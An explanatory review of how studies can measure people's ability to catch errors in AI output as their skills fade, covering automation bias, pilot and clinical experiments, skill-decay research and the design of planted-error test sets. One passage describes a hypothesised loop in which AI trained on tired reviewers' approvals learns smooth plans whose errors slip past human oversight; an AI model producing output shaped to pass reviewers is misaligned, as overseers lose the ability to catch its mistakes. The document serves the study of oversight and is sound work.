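# Measuring people's ability to detect AI errors in studies of deskilling

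## What deskilling studies measure and what an error-detection outcome adds

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the work. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, trace the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps an operator able to handle abnormal conditions. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), each act of delegation in medical training may be reasonable, even efficient, but the skill declines as those acts accumulate.

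Deskilling covers only skills that the person already had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adopts Berzin and Topol's terms, which distinguish deskilling from "never-skilling", where the AI does the work through which a beginner would have learned, and from "mis-skilling", where a person learns a skill wrongly by absorbing the AI's mistakes. So a study of deskilling needs some evidence of what people could do before the tool arrived, because a poor score may otherwise come from someone who never learned the skill.

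Researchers usually measure deskilling by unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task alone after the tool is taken away. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system (not an AI one) continuously for more than a decade. When the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026). The best-known result on AI, a fall in how often Polish endoscopists found precancerous growths without their AI aid, also measures unaided performance, because the doctors were looking for growths rather than for mistakes by the AI. That result comes from what *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls "one contested observational study". For surgical training, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) proposes periodic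 "AI-off" assessments, in which trainees reach a diagnosis and a treatment plan before seeing any AI recommendation.

### From producing to reviewing

Unaided performance matters most when people might lose access to the tool. In many jobs the tool stays, and the person's work changes from writing the first version to judging one that the AI wrote. Software is the clearest example. On 22 April 2026 Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn. The figure is self-reported, and Pichai has since called it "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. It also doesn't distinguish code that engineers read closely before approving from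 code they only glanced at.

The evidence that engineers now spend their days reviewing code is weaker than one might expect. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), a longitudinal study, collected engineers' own reports of whether they spent more or less time on each kind of task. Reviewing code was the only task that scored above neutral, and only modestly. Testing stayed below neutral throughout, so more engineers thought they were doing less of it than thought they were doing more. The study proposes the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it, which take the place of writing code. If the amount of AI code grew faster than the time people spent evaluating it, each piece got less attention, but reports of time spent can't show whether that happened.

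People in this position may never again write the code or the letter from scratch, but they will still sign off on thousands of AI drafts, so a test with the AI switched off leaves out a large part of their job. An error-detection outcome measures how well people find mistakes in AI output, rather than how well they produce the work themselves. A study can measure both. Vaishya and Vaish's proposal does so, since it would have trainees work through cases with the AI off and also face scenarios in which the AI and an expert disagree.

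### The basic design

A researcher shows a set of AI outputs, some with known errors and some without, to people who have used an AI tool for some time, and records which outputs they flag. Months later she repeats the test with new outputs of similar difficulty. She also gives both tests to people who have used the tool less. If both groups get worse by the same amount, using the tool is probably not the cause.

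The known errors are usually ones that researchers planted in the output. Ordinary AI output has no complete list of its errors, so nobody can count how many a reviewer missed. Errors may also be too rare to fill a test, which is the reason Gan and Gan give for planting them. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants did writing tasks with an AI tool that first generated a plan and then a draft based on it. The experimenters put "synthetic bugs" into the plans; in one task, the bug was a missing step. Everyone had to use the tool, so everyone judged the same plans and drafts. A score based on planted errors covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

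A hit is a faulty item that the reviewer flags, a miss is a faulty item they let through, and a false alarm is a clean item they flag. The hit rate is the share of faulty items flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items flagged. A study needs both rates, because a reviewer who flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate. Researchers can use the two rates together to work out how well a reviewer tells faulty items from clean ones and how readily they flag items.

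An invented case shows why producing work and checking it need separate scores. At a benefits office, an AI system drafts decision letters, and two caseworkers, Marta and Joe, approve them. A tester gives both caseworkers the same 20 drafts, 8 with a planted error and 12 with no errors.

Marta wrote these letters by hand for fifteen years, and she still writes them quickly and well with the AI switched off. The AI's drafts read much like her own letters, so she skims them. She flags 2 of the 8 faulty drafts and none of the clean ones. Joe joined after the AI was introduced. Without it, he writes a stiff letter with its paragraphs in the wrong order, but he checks every date and sum in a draft against the applicant's file.

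| | Letter written without AI | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Good | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Joe | Poor | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 12 |

A researcher who measured only unaided performance would worry about Joe and miss Marta's poor error detection. Vaishya and Vaish describe a trainee rather like Joe, a resident who becomes very good at verifying an AI's answer "without learning how to generate one". They regard that as a failure of training, and for a surgeon it plainly would be. But Joe's weak letter is not a sign of deskilling, because he never had the skill. Marta's score doesn't show deskilling yet either, because the office has tested her only once and she may always have skimmed.

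### Wrong advice and missing advice

Automation researchers call Marta's trouble automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's recommendations, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, which describes the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The term covers both commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not point it out.

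If a draft letter gives the applicant 30 days to appeal when the rule is 14, and Marta approves it, she has made a commission error. If the file holds a doctor's note that should have changed the decision, and Marta doesn't notice that the draft never mentions it, she has made an omission error. The wrong deadline is on the page, where she can question it, but to catch the missing note she has to know what belongs in the letter or check the file.

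Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) measured both kinds in an experiment on prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for nine invented patients from lists of medicines. Each list contained exactly one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software gave correct alerts. In others it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. In the control scenarios it did no checking, and the students knew that. The students could consult a drug reference throughout, and the experimenters had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check.

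| | Missed the dangerous medicine | Refused the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts (control) | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The control row is needed to interpret the other rows. Participants missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines when the alerts were faulty, but they missed about half when there were no alerts, so the effect of the faulty alerts is the difference, 28.7 percentage points. That difference may combine the effect of lacking a true alert with distraction from the real danger by a false one, since every scenario that lacked the true alert also contained a false alert. The experiment also measured reliance on a tool rather than the loss of a skill. The participants were students, and the software was a simulated alert system, much simpler than a current AI model that drafts whole documents.

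Lyell and colleagues' commission errors were refusals of safe medicines, which are false alarms in the scoring scheme above. Marta's commission error, approving a wrong deadline, is a miss. Whether a mistake counts as commission or omission depends on what the automation did, whereas hits, misses and false alarms describe what the reviewer did with the item. A study of AI review has to record both classifications, or researchers can't tell from a high miss rate whether people are accepting false statements or failing to notice missing ones.

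Experience reduces commission errors but does not eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had made. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters set the error rate of 12 in 40, so these percentages do not carry over to a clinic.

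Complacency is a related idea. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as monitoring an automated system less often than one should, with performance failing as a result. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, so a better AI tool may get less scrutiny. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research on both ideas, which earlier work had mostly treated separately, and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention.

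Researchers distinguish complacency from automation bias in different ways. Mosier's definition of automation bias includes omission errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. A workable distinction is that complacency means monitoring too little, while automation bias means letting the automation replace one's own judgement. A person can show automation bias without being complacent in this sense. Lyell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

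Many researchers have measured complacency by whether people detect the automation's errors, or how long they take. This is convenient, but it assumes that complacency is why people miss errors or detect them late. A person may also miss an error because they no longer know enough to recognise it.

### Why a reviewer may catch fewer errors

Suppose the office had tested Marta a year earlier and she had caught 6 of the 8 planted errors. The drop from 6 to 2 would have at least three possible explanations.

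She may have less skill. After a year of approving drafts, she no longer remembers the appeal rules, so a 30-day deadline looks right to her. This is deskilling in the strict sense, and she would miss the error even if she read every line carefully.

The reviewer may be checking less. She still knows the rule, but she has stopped opening the files because the last three hundred drafts were fine. Automation bias and complacency both fall into this category. Gan and Gan insist on separating deference to the aid from a decline in competence, even when both lead a reviewer to approve the same bad letter.

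Or the errors may have become harder to spot. Perhaps the first test used misspelt names and impossible dates, copied from the mistakes the AI made at the time, and the second used plausible but wrong sums from a newer version. Marta could be as able and careful as before and still score 2.

The office would respond differently to each. If Marta has forgotten the rules, practice and retraining would help. If she has merely stopped opening the files, they would do little, and her workload or the way the drafts reach her may need to change. If the errors are harder to spot, she may need a better way of checking than she ever had. The office cannot tell which of these it faces by comparing her two scores. Gan and Gan make the same objection to before-and-after studies of unaided performance, which can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from a change in effort or in the mix of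 cases.

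## The argument that checking is more at risk than producing

If Marta has forgotten the appeal rules, she will probably write worse letters as well as miss more errors. The argument that her checking is the greater worry has five steps:

1. To check a draft well, people need knowledge that they built up by writing drafts themselves.
2. When the AI writes the drafts, they stop getting that practice.
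3. Reading finished drafts is weaker practice, because a reviewer who misses an error usually never hears about it.
4. While the AI is mostly right, most approvals are correct whatever the reviewer does, so nobody sees the loss.
5. The reviewer may therefore miss a rare, serious error that everyone assumed she would catch.

All five steps could be true even if checking declines no faster than producing, because forgetting a rule harms both. The two differ more clearly in how easily people notice the decline. A caseworker who can no longer write a letter finds out the first time the AI is down, whereas one who can no longer spot a wrong deadline may go on approving drafts for years. So "more at risk" can mean that checking declines faster or that its decline is harder to notice, and the evidence for a faster decline is much weaker.

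### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about people who run industrial process plants. Automation leaves these operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks require knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that someone who only watches will lose this knowledge, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and because this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. She suspected that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

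Bainbridge thought it was close to impossible for a person to monitor an automated system effectively. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, if the designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

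Bainbridge argued that operators need the skills for controlling a process in order to monitor it, and that monitoring doesn't maintain those skills. She did not claim that the ability to check fades faster than the ability to do the work. She thought manual control deteriorates too, so a former expert who takes over after a long spell of monitoring may make the process oscillate around its target.

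### Airline pilots in a simulator

Three decades later, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots averaged 17,844 flying hours and had spent 73% of their flying time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates and follows the route, and 89% in aircraft with a flight director, which shows the pilot what control inputs to make. Each pilot spent about five hours on the experiment. The copilot worked for the experimenters and carried out routine requests but never pointed out a problem.

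The pilots flew an arrival on autopilot. They also flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) by hand, with and without the flight director. In another part, they navigated with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight management computer.

The experimenters then tested whether pilots could recognise failed instruments. Without telling the pilots, they disabled the system that normally announces such failures. They put an error into the pilot's own altimeter, and later into the heading indicator, while the cockpit's other altimeters and heading indicators still worked. Finally, they blocked the airspeed sensors, so every airspeed display was wrong.

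The pilots' hand flying held up well, although only 2 of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. On the arrival, pilots flying without either aid strayed from their assigned course in 1 of 48 cases, from their speed in 7 and from their altitude in 5, compared with 0, 4 and 1 with the autopilot on. These differences were not statistically significant. The worst result was for speed during the missed approach, when pilots flying by hand strayed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director on, compared with 2 of 32 with it off.

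The pilots did worse at navigation. All except one tuned the radio beacon correctly, but four never set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. One pilot made no errors. Because nearly all the pilots could still operate the equipment, Casner and colleagues attributed the serious errors to pilots losing track of where they were and what came next.

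The results on failed instruments come closest to an error-detection outcome:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left the assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

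In 47 of 48 cases the pilot noticed that something was wrong, which is some evidence against the view that automation makes people stop noticing failures. The pilots had more trouble responding correctly. In the altimeter case, three-quarters of them disregarded the flight director and followed the broken altimeter, which is the reverse of automation bias. All five pilots who did not check another altimeter left their altitude. During the airspeed failure, eight pilots set off the stall warning at most twice, and the other eight set it off 4 to 13 times. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the failures, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

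About every two minutes, except during the failure events, the experimenters also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the automation flies. The correlations are consistent with that, but there were only 16 pilots, and some people may be less attentive with or without automation.

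The study is limited evidence about checking for two reasons. It tested each pilot only once, so its evidence that skills declined depends on what pilots remembered of their early training. It also compared hand-eye skills with mental ones, not producing with checking. Navigating from charts, which was among the pilots' weakest skills, is producing, since the pilot works out the route. Writing and checking a benefits letter are both mental work, so a finding that mental skills fade more than manual ones does not predict which ability Marta will lose first.

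### How quickly unused skills fade

The same difficulty affects the best-known review of skill loss. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) gathered 189 results from 53 articles and analysed 178 of them after removing outliers. In most of the studies, researchers trained people, then tested them immediately and again after a period without practice. The review expressed each loss in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary, to put results from different tests on one scale.

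People lost 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive ones. They lost 1.00 on tasks scored for accuracy, but only 0.32 on tasks scored for speed. Checking letters and writing them correctly are both cognitive work that an office would score on accuracy, so both belong with the skills that fade more.

The same review's comparison of recognition and recall is more relevant to the question. People pick out the right answer in a recognition test and produce it themselves in a recall test. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.85 with recognition tests and 0.96 with recall tests. If checking resembles recognition, it should fade slightly less than producing. But the difference is small, only 19 of the results came from recognition tests, and finding an unmarked error in a page of good prose is much harder than choosing from a list.

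These numbers don't transfer easily to people who review AI work. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the results. The participants had also stopped using the skill altogether, whereas Marta reads letters all day. Arthur and colleagues did not focus on perceptual skills, the ability to tell stimuli apart and classify them, which is much of what a radiologist does.

Newer reviews don't settle the matter. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) drew on 457 reports and estimated that people lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months without use, measured by accuracy, or 13 months, measured by speed. But *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind that review, included only skills with a physical component and excluded recognition tests. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational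 Training* (Wang, 2010) covered research relevant to workplaces and found a much smaller average loss, 0.38 standard deviations, with no clear linear relationship to time without practice. None of these is a sound basis for estimating how quickly people who review AI output lose their skill.

### The argument applied to AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask the user to approve some of them. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence or doubt a conclusion, and they need both habits when an approval request arrives. They also get so many requests that they stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue.

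Mitchell and colleagues add a step that Bainbridge could not have drawn on in 1983, which is that developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired reviewers approve any plan that reads smoothly, the training may reward smooth plans, and later versions would then make errors that reviewers are less likely to catch. The paper presents this as a potential feedback loop that nobody has yet shown to operate. If it did operate, reviewers would get worse at catching errors while the errors became harder to catch, and a falling score would reflect both changes.

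The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues cites mostly indirect evidence for lost ability, including people's own reports of losing concentration, studies of over-reliance, and a brain-activity study of essay writers. To support the argument, repeated tests would need to show that the same people catch fewer AI errors than they used to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something close to such a test, in which organisations would plant known errors in an agent's output and treat a missed one as grounds for a break, a change of duties or retraining.

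In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, descriptions of 2,078 job tasks and had it write scenarios of what might go wrong if an AI agent helped with each task or took it over. "Capability Erosion", which includes the loss of workers' skills and of their ability to oversee the agent, accounted for 21.3% of the 8,356 scenarios, second only to mistakes by the agents. Readers could easily mistake this share of model-written scenarios for a measurement of skill loss.

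That percentage counts imagined scenarios, not people who lost a skill. The prompt also told the model to consider how people interact with agents, using a framework that already listed over-reliance as a risk, which made scenarios about it somewhat more likely. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450 sampled scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average, so people in these jobs find the worry believable. La Malfa and colleagues reasonably used imagined cases because incident databases record visible harm and tend to miss a slow loss of skill. But their category combines lost skill with lost oversight, so it can't show which goes first.

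### Objections to each step

The claim that checking depends on knowledge gained by producing holds only for some errors. Checking can be much easier than producing. Almost anyone can confirm that the sum in a letter matches the sum in the file, even if they could never have written the letter. Joe's method is this kind of check, and he didn't learn it by writing letters. The claim is stronger when the reviewer has nothing to compare the draft with, or must notice something missing from it, such as the doctor's note. Even then, an organisation can sometimes supply the knowledge the reviewer lacks. Bainbridge observed that operators could monitor more easily if a display showed the target values, and the benefits office could likewise print the correct appeal deadline beside each draft.

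A second objection is that people who work with AI may lose practice at producing while gaining practice at checking. Marta used to write a handful of letters a day and now reads dozens. The software engineers in the longitudinal study described earlier also reported doing somewhat more reviewing. People might get better at checking AI, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their second point seems stronger, since a reviewer who has learned one version's typical mistakes may look for the wrong ones in the next.

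How much practice people get also varies with how they use the tool. Gan and Gan cite a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which the effect of AI help on learning a programming library varied with how people used it. Eleven of the 16 pilots still flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes.

More checking will improve a reviewer only if she learns which errors she missed, so the argument is strong for some jobs and weak for others. Bainbridge noted that people controlling a process by hand often see the result within seconds and can correct their own mistakes. A caseworker never had feedback like that. If Marta had written the wrong deadline herself, she might have heard about it weeks later or not at all, so she loses less feedback than a plant operator does by moving to reviewing. An engineer reviewing AI code can still run it and see whether it fails.

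Organisations can also supply feedback by planting errors and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Bainbridge warned, however, that operators would stop trusting the computer if designers deliberately made it fail more often. An office that plants errors would need to make clear which mistakes it had planted.

The claim that the loss stays hidden is the hardest to dispute, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 1% of the AI's drafts contain an error, and that Marta's hit rate falls from 75% to 25%. Of the 20 faulty drafts in every 2,000, she used to let 5 through and now lets 15 through, so the share of correct letters falls from 99.75% to 99.25%. No manager would spot that from complaints. By the same arithmetic, the decline does little damage while the AI stays this accurate, unless the ten extra errors are serious. It would do much more damage if a new version made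 mistakes in 10% of drafts.

Training might also replace the lost practice. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can preserve people's ability to check without preserving every task through which they first learned it. They cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. US rules for nuclear reactors require both ordinary work and rehearsal. An operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep active status, and must practise specified abnormal events every year.

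Bainbridge favoured simulators too, but noted that they cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies. She expected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might require the greatest investment in training. The pilots who had practised puzzling readings handled them no better, which is a reason to test whether training works rather than assume it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. This would probably maintain their ability to produce, but whether it also maintains their ability to check depends on the first step of the argument, which is true of only some errors.

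### What would show that checking declines faster

To test this argument, a researcher would have to measure checking and producing in the same people, before and after a period of AI use, and put the results on comparable scales. Casner and colleagues tested hand flying, navigation and the recognition of failures in the same pilots, but only once and in different units. There is no obvious way to compare the severity of straying 300 feet from an assigned altitude with that of failing to check a second altimeter.

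Before-and-after scores have the same problem. Suppose Marta's own letters fall from 9 marks out of 10 to 7, while her hits fall from 6 out of 8 to 4. Both scores drop by two, but her checking drops further proportionally, by 33% against 22%. If the test had used easier errors, her letters might have shown the larger proportional drop. Converting both losses to standard deviations, as Arthur and colleagues did, only partly solves this. A test with eight errors gives noisy scores, and the noise widens the spread between people, so the same real loss is a smaller number of standard deviations.

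A better approach is to build both tests from the same rules. For each rule on appeals, the office would give Marta one case where she writes the letter and another where she checks a draft that breaks the rule. If she writes "14 days" in her own letter but approves a draft that allows 30, she still knows the rule but failed to apply it when checking. If she gets both wrong, she has probably forgotten it. Checking has declined faster than writing if, across many rules and caseworkers, people more often apply a rule in their own letters but miss it in drafts than the reverse.

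The two tests should be about equally difficult at the start, because someone who first scores 95% on one and 55% on the other has much less room to fall on the second. The checking test also needs some drafts without errors, so that false alarms affect the score.

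## Choosing which AI errors to plant

Marta's hit rate depends partly on which eight errors the tester planted. She might have caught all eight if they had been misspelt names, and none if they had been missing doctor's notes. The meaning of a reviewer's score therefore depends on the probe set, which is the full collection of faulty and clean test items.

### Building a probe set

The tester first lists the mistakes that would do harm if a reviewer missed them. At the benefits office, these would include a wrong appeal deadline, a wrong payment and missing medical evidence. The list has to be specific. Gan and Gan define an organisation's verification capacity as its ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated check, so an office can have a high capacity for detecting wrong payments and none for detecting missing evidence.

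Next, she collects mistakes that the AI has actually made. Complaints and caseworkers' corrections are easy places to look, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so she also needs to audit a random sample of drafts closely.

The sample of errors should come from real work, because exercises can produce a different mix. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) compared the errors AI models made on programming exercises with those they made on real software projects. On the exercises, 72% were assertion errors, where the code ran but its result failed a test. On the real projects, the most common kind, at just under half, was the attribute error, where the code tries to use a part of an object that doesn't exist.

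The tester then decides whether to use the AI's faulty drafts as they are or write errors into correct ones. A real faulty draft may contain several mistakes, and she may not find enough of the kind she needs. If she writes the error herself, she knows exactly what it is and where. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of faulty programs, uses inserted bugs because researchers can't collect natural AI bugs at scale. They often don't know where code came from and can't get access to much of it. As a compromise, the tester can copy a mistake the AI made in one case into a correct draft about another.

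AI models can also write the errors if given strict instructions. *Tricky²* had two OpenAI models insert exactly one new bug from a fixed list of types, record its position, and leave comments and formatting unchanged. *FLAWS* (2025), which planted errors in scientific papers, found that models sometimes produced superficial or stylistic mistakes until the prompt required a conceptual flaw.

Experts then have to confirm that each faulty item is wrong and each clean item is right. The second check is easy to neglect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges, which are models that compare an AI-written clinical note with the transcript of the consultation and flag problems. They needed both faulty and clean notes, and considered taking the clean ones from two public collections of notes written by clinicians. But when AI models audited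 98 of those notes against the transcripts, they found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

Doctors might dispute some of those discrepancies, but a physician on the team checked eight repaired notes and agreed each time that the repair had fixed a real defect. Anyone who had assumed the original notes were error-free would have counted correct flags as false alarms.

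Making a note faulty was also harder than it sounds. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, so deleting a sentence often left the fact elsewhere. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, and only 71 passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The team discarded the failed attempts instead of fixing them.

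Mistakes in the answer key can look like weaknesses in the reviewers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested AI models that review the code used to design computer chips. At first, most of the models seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs from one source, but this result came from faults in the simulations used to determine which designs were wrong.

Two experts who did not write the errors should judge each item, with as much time and reference material as they want. They should first judge it without knowing whether it contains an error, because people tend to agree that something is an error once someone has pointed it out. If an expert misses a planted error, the tester should show it to them and ask again. An error that the expert recognizes only then is valid but hard to detect. If the expert still doesn't agree that it is an error, the tester should drop the item.

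A pilot group of people similar to the eventual reviewers then takes the test. Their answers show which errors are too easy or too hard. They also show which error-free items people flag, and those items are worth rereading in case the experts missed a real mistake.

Finally, the tester divides the items into versions of equal difficulty, matching them error by error. If version A has a letter with a wrong deadline that 60% of the pilot group caught, version B needs one that about 60% caught. Half of the reviewers take A first and half take B first, so that any remaining difference in difficulty is not mistaken for a change in the reviewers' ability.

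### How planted errors can differ

The table shows seven properties that may affect whether a reviewer catches an error, with examples from the benefits office.

| Property | One kind | The other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing | The letter gives the wrong deadline | The letter leaves out the deadline |
| Visible or silent | A date of 31 February | A plausible date that is a week out |
| Slip or reasoning | The letter adds up the payments wrongly | The sum is right, but the letter applies the wrong rule |
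| Expectation | The AI refuses someone whose case looks strong | The AI refuses someone whose case looks weak but who qualifies |
| Direction | The payment is too low | The payment is too high |
| Severity | A misspelt street name | A payment stopped by mistake |
| Evidence | The file contains the correct figure | The applicant gave it in a phone call that nobody recorded |

Omissions should make up a large share of a probe set for clinical notes. Fox and colleagues cite three human audits of AI-written notes, in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. AI judges are also bad at finding them. Fox and colleagues had eight designs of judge score a faulty note and its clean copy. The judges ranked the pair correctly 79–94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50–63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Fox works for Composo,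 which runs a judge of this kind in its own evaluation service. The poor result doesn't obviously serve the company's commercial interest, although the paper also presents methods that perform better. If an organisation runs such a judge before a person sees the note, most of the errors left for the person may be omissions.

Doctors also miss omissions, but not much more often than other errors. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and could edit each one before sending it, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a typo in the name of a medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19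 vaccination, and failures to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot and, in a child, diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In the child's case, the AI gave generic advice about stomach viruses.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians (65%) missed each error. On average, they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% sent a faulty draft without any edits, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A researcher who counted any edit as a sign of careful checking would overestimate how many errors these physicians caught.

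The comparison between kinds of error rests on only four drafts, which differed in several ways. The typo was a visible slip in a single word. The missed ketoacidosis was a dangerous failure of reasoning, and the draft fitted what a doctor might expect because stomach bugs are common in children. Only five physicians flagged it, and the study can't show whether the others missed it because the draft left something out, because the advice sounded plausible, or for some other reason. More physicians would have made the catch rates for these four drafts more precise, but the researchers would have needed more drafts with omissions to learn about omissions in general.

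The direction of an error can matter even when the correct answer is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each marked one student exercise. They saw which of the student's five answers were correct and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed mark was too harsh. The others saw one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed mark was too lenient. The experimenters told about half of the teachers that the proposed mark came from an AI system and the rest that it came from a colleague.

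A teacher who left the proposed mark alone would be 3 points from the fair one. The average distances were as follows:

| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that when the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with a colleague's mark. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis of both groups also found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. An experimenter who had planted only lenient errors would have concluded that teachers defer to AI no more than to a colleague.

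Even so, the teachers ended up further from the fair mark when the proposed one was too lenient, whoever they thought had given it. Deferring more to the AI is different from missing more errors, and in this experiment the two occurred with opposite kinds of error. Every proposed mark was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct one. At the benefits office, the equivalent errors would be underpayments and overpayments, and a balanced probe set would contain both.

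Faulty reasoning is harder to plant than a slip. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) asked people to find errors in an AI's step-by-step working. Each faulty example contained one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. A reader can find a wrong calculation by redoing one step. Every step after a false premise may follow correctly, so the reader has to question the premise itself.

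Graders also disagree about severity unless someone defines it. Fox and colleagues asked two AI models to grade how much various clinical details mattered, and the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With written definitions, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66, although the models and most of the details had also changed. A physician graded 20 of the details without seeing the models' answers and called only three of the models' seven "critical" details critical. The tester should write the definitions first and have experts in the job apply them.

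It is unfair to count an error as missed if nothing in front of the reviewer contradicts it. *FLAWS* therefore required that each error be detectable from the text alone. Fox and colleagues asked a physician whether ten supposed omissions were real, but most of the items showed only part of the note. The physician declined to answer two, commenting on one that they would need to see more of the note. If Marta has the applicant's file at work, she should have it during the test. If she doesn't have it at work, a planted error that contradicts the file would test the office's procedures rather than Marta.

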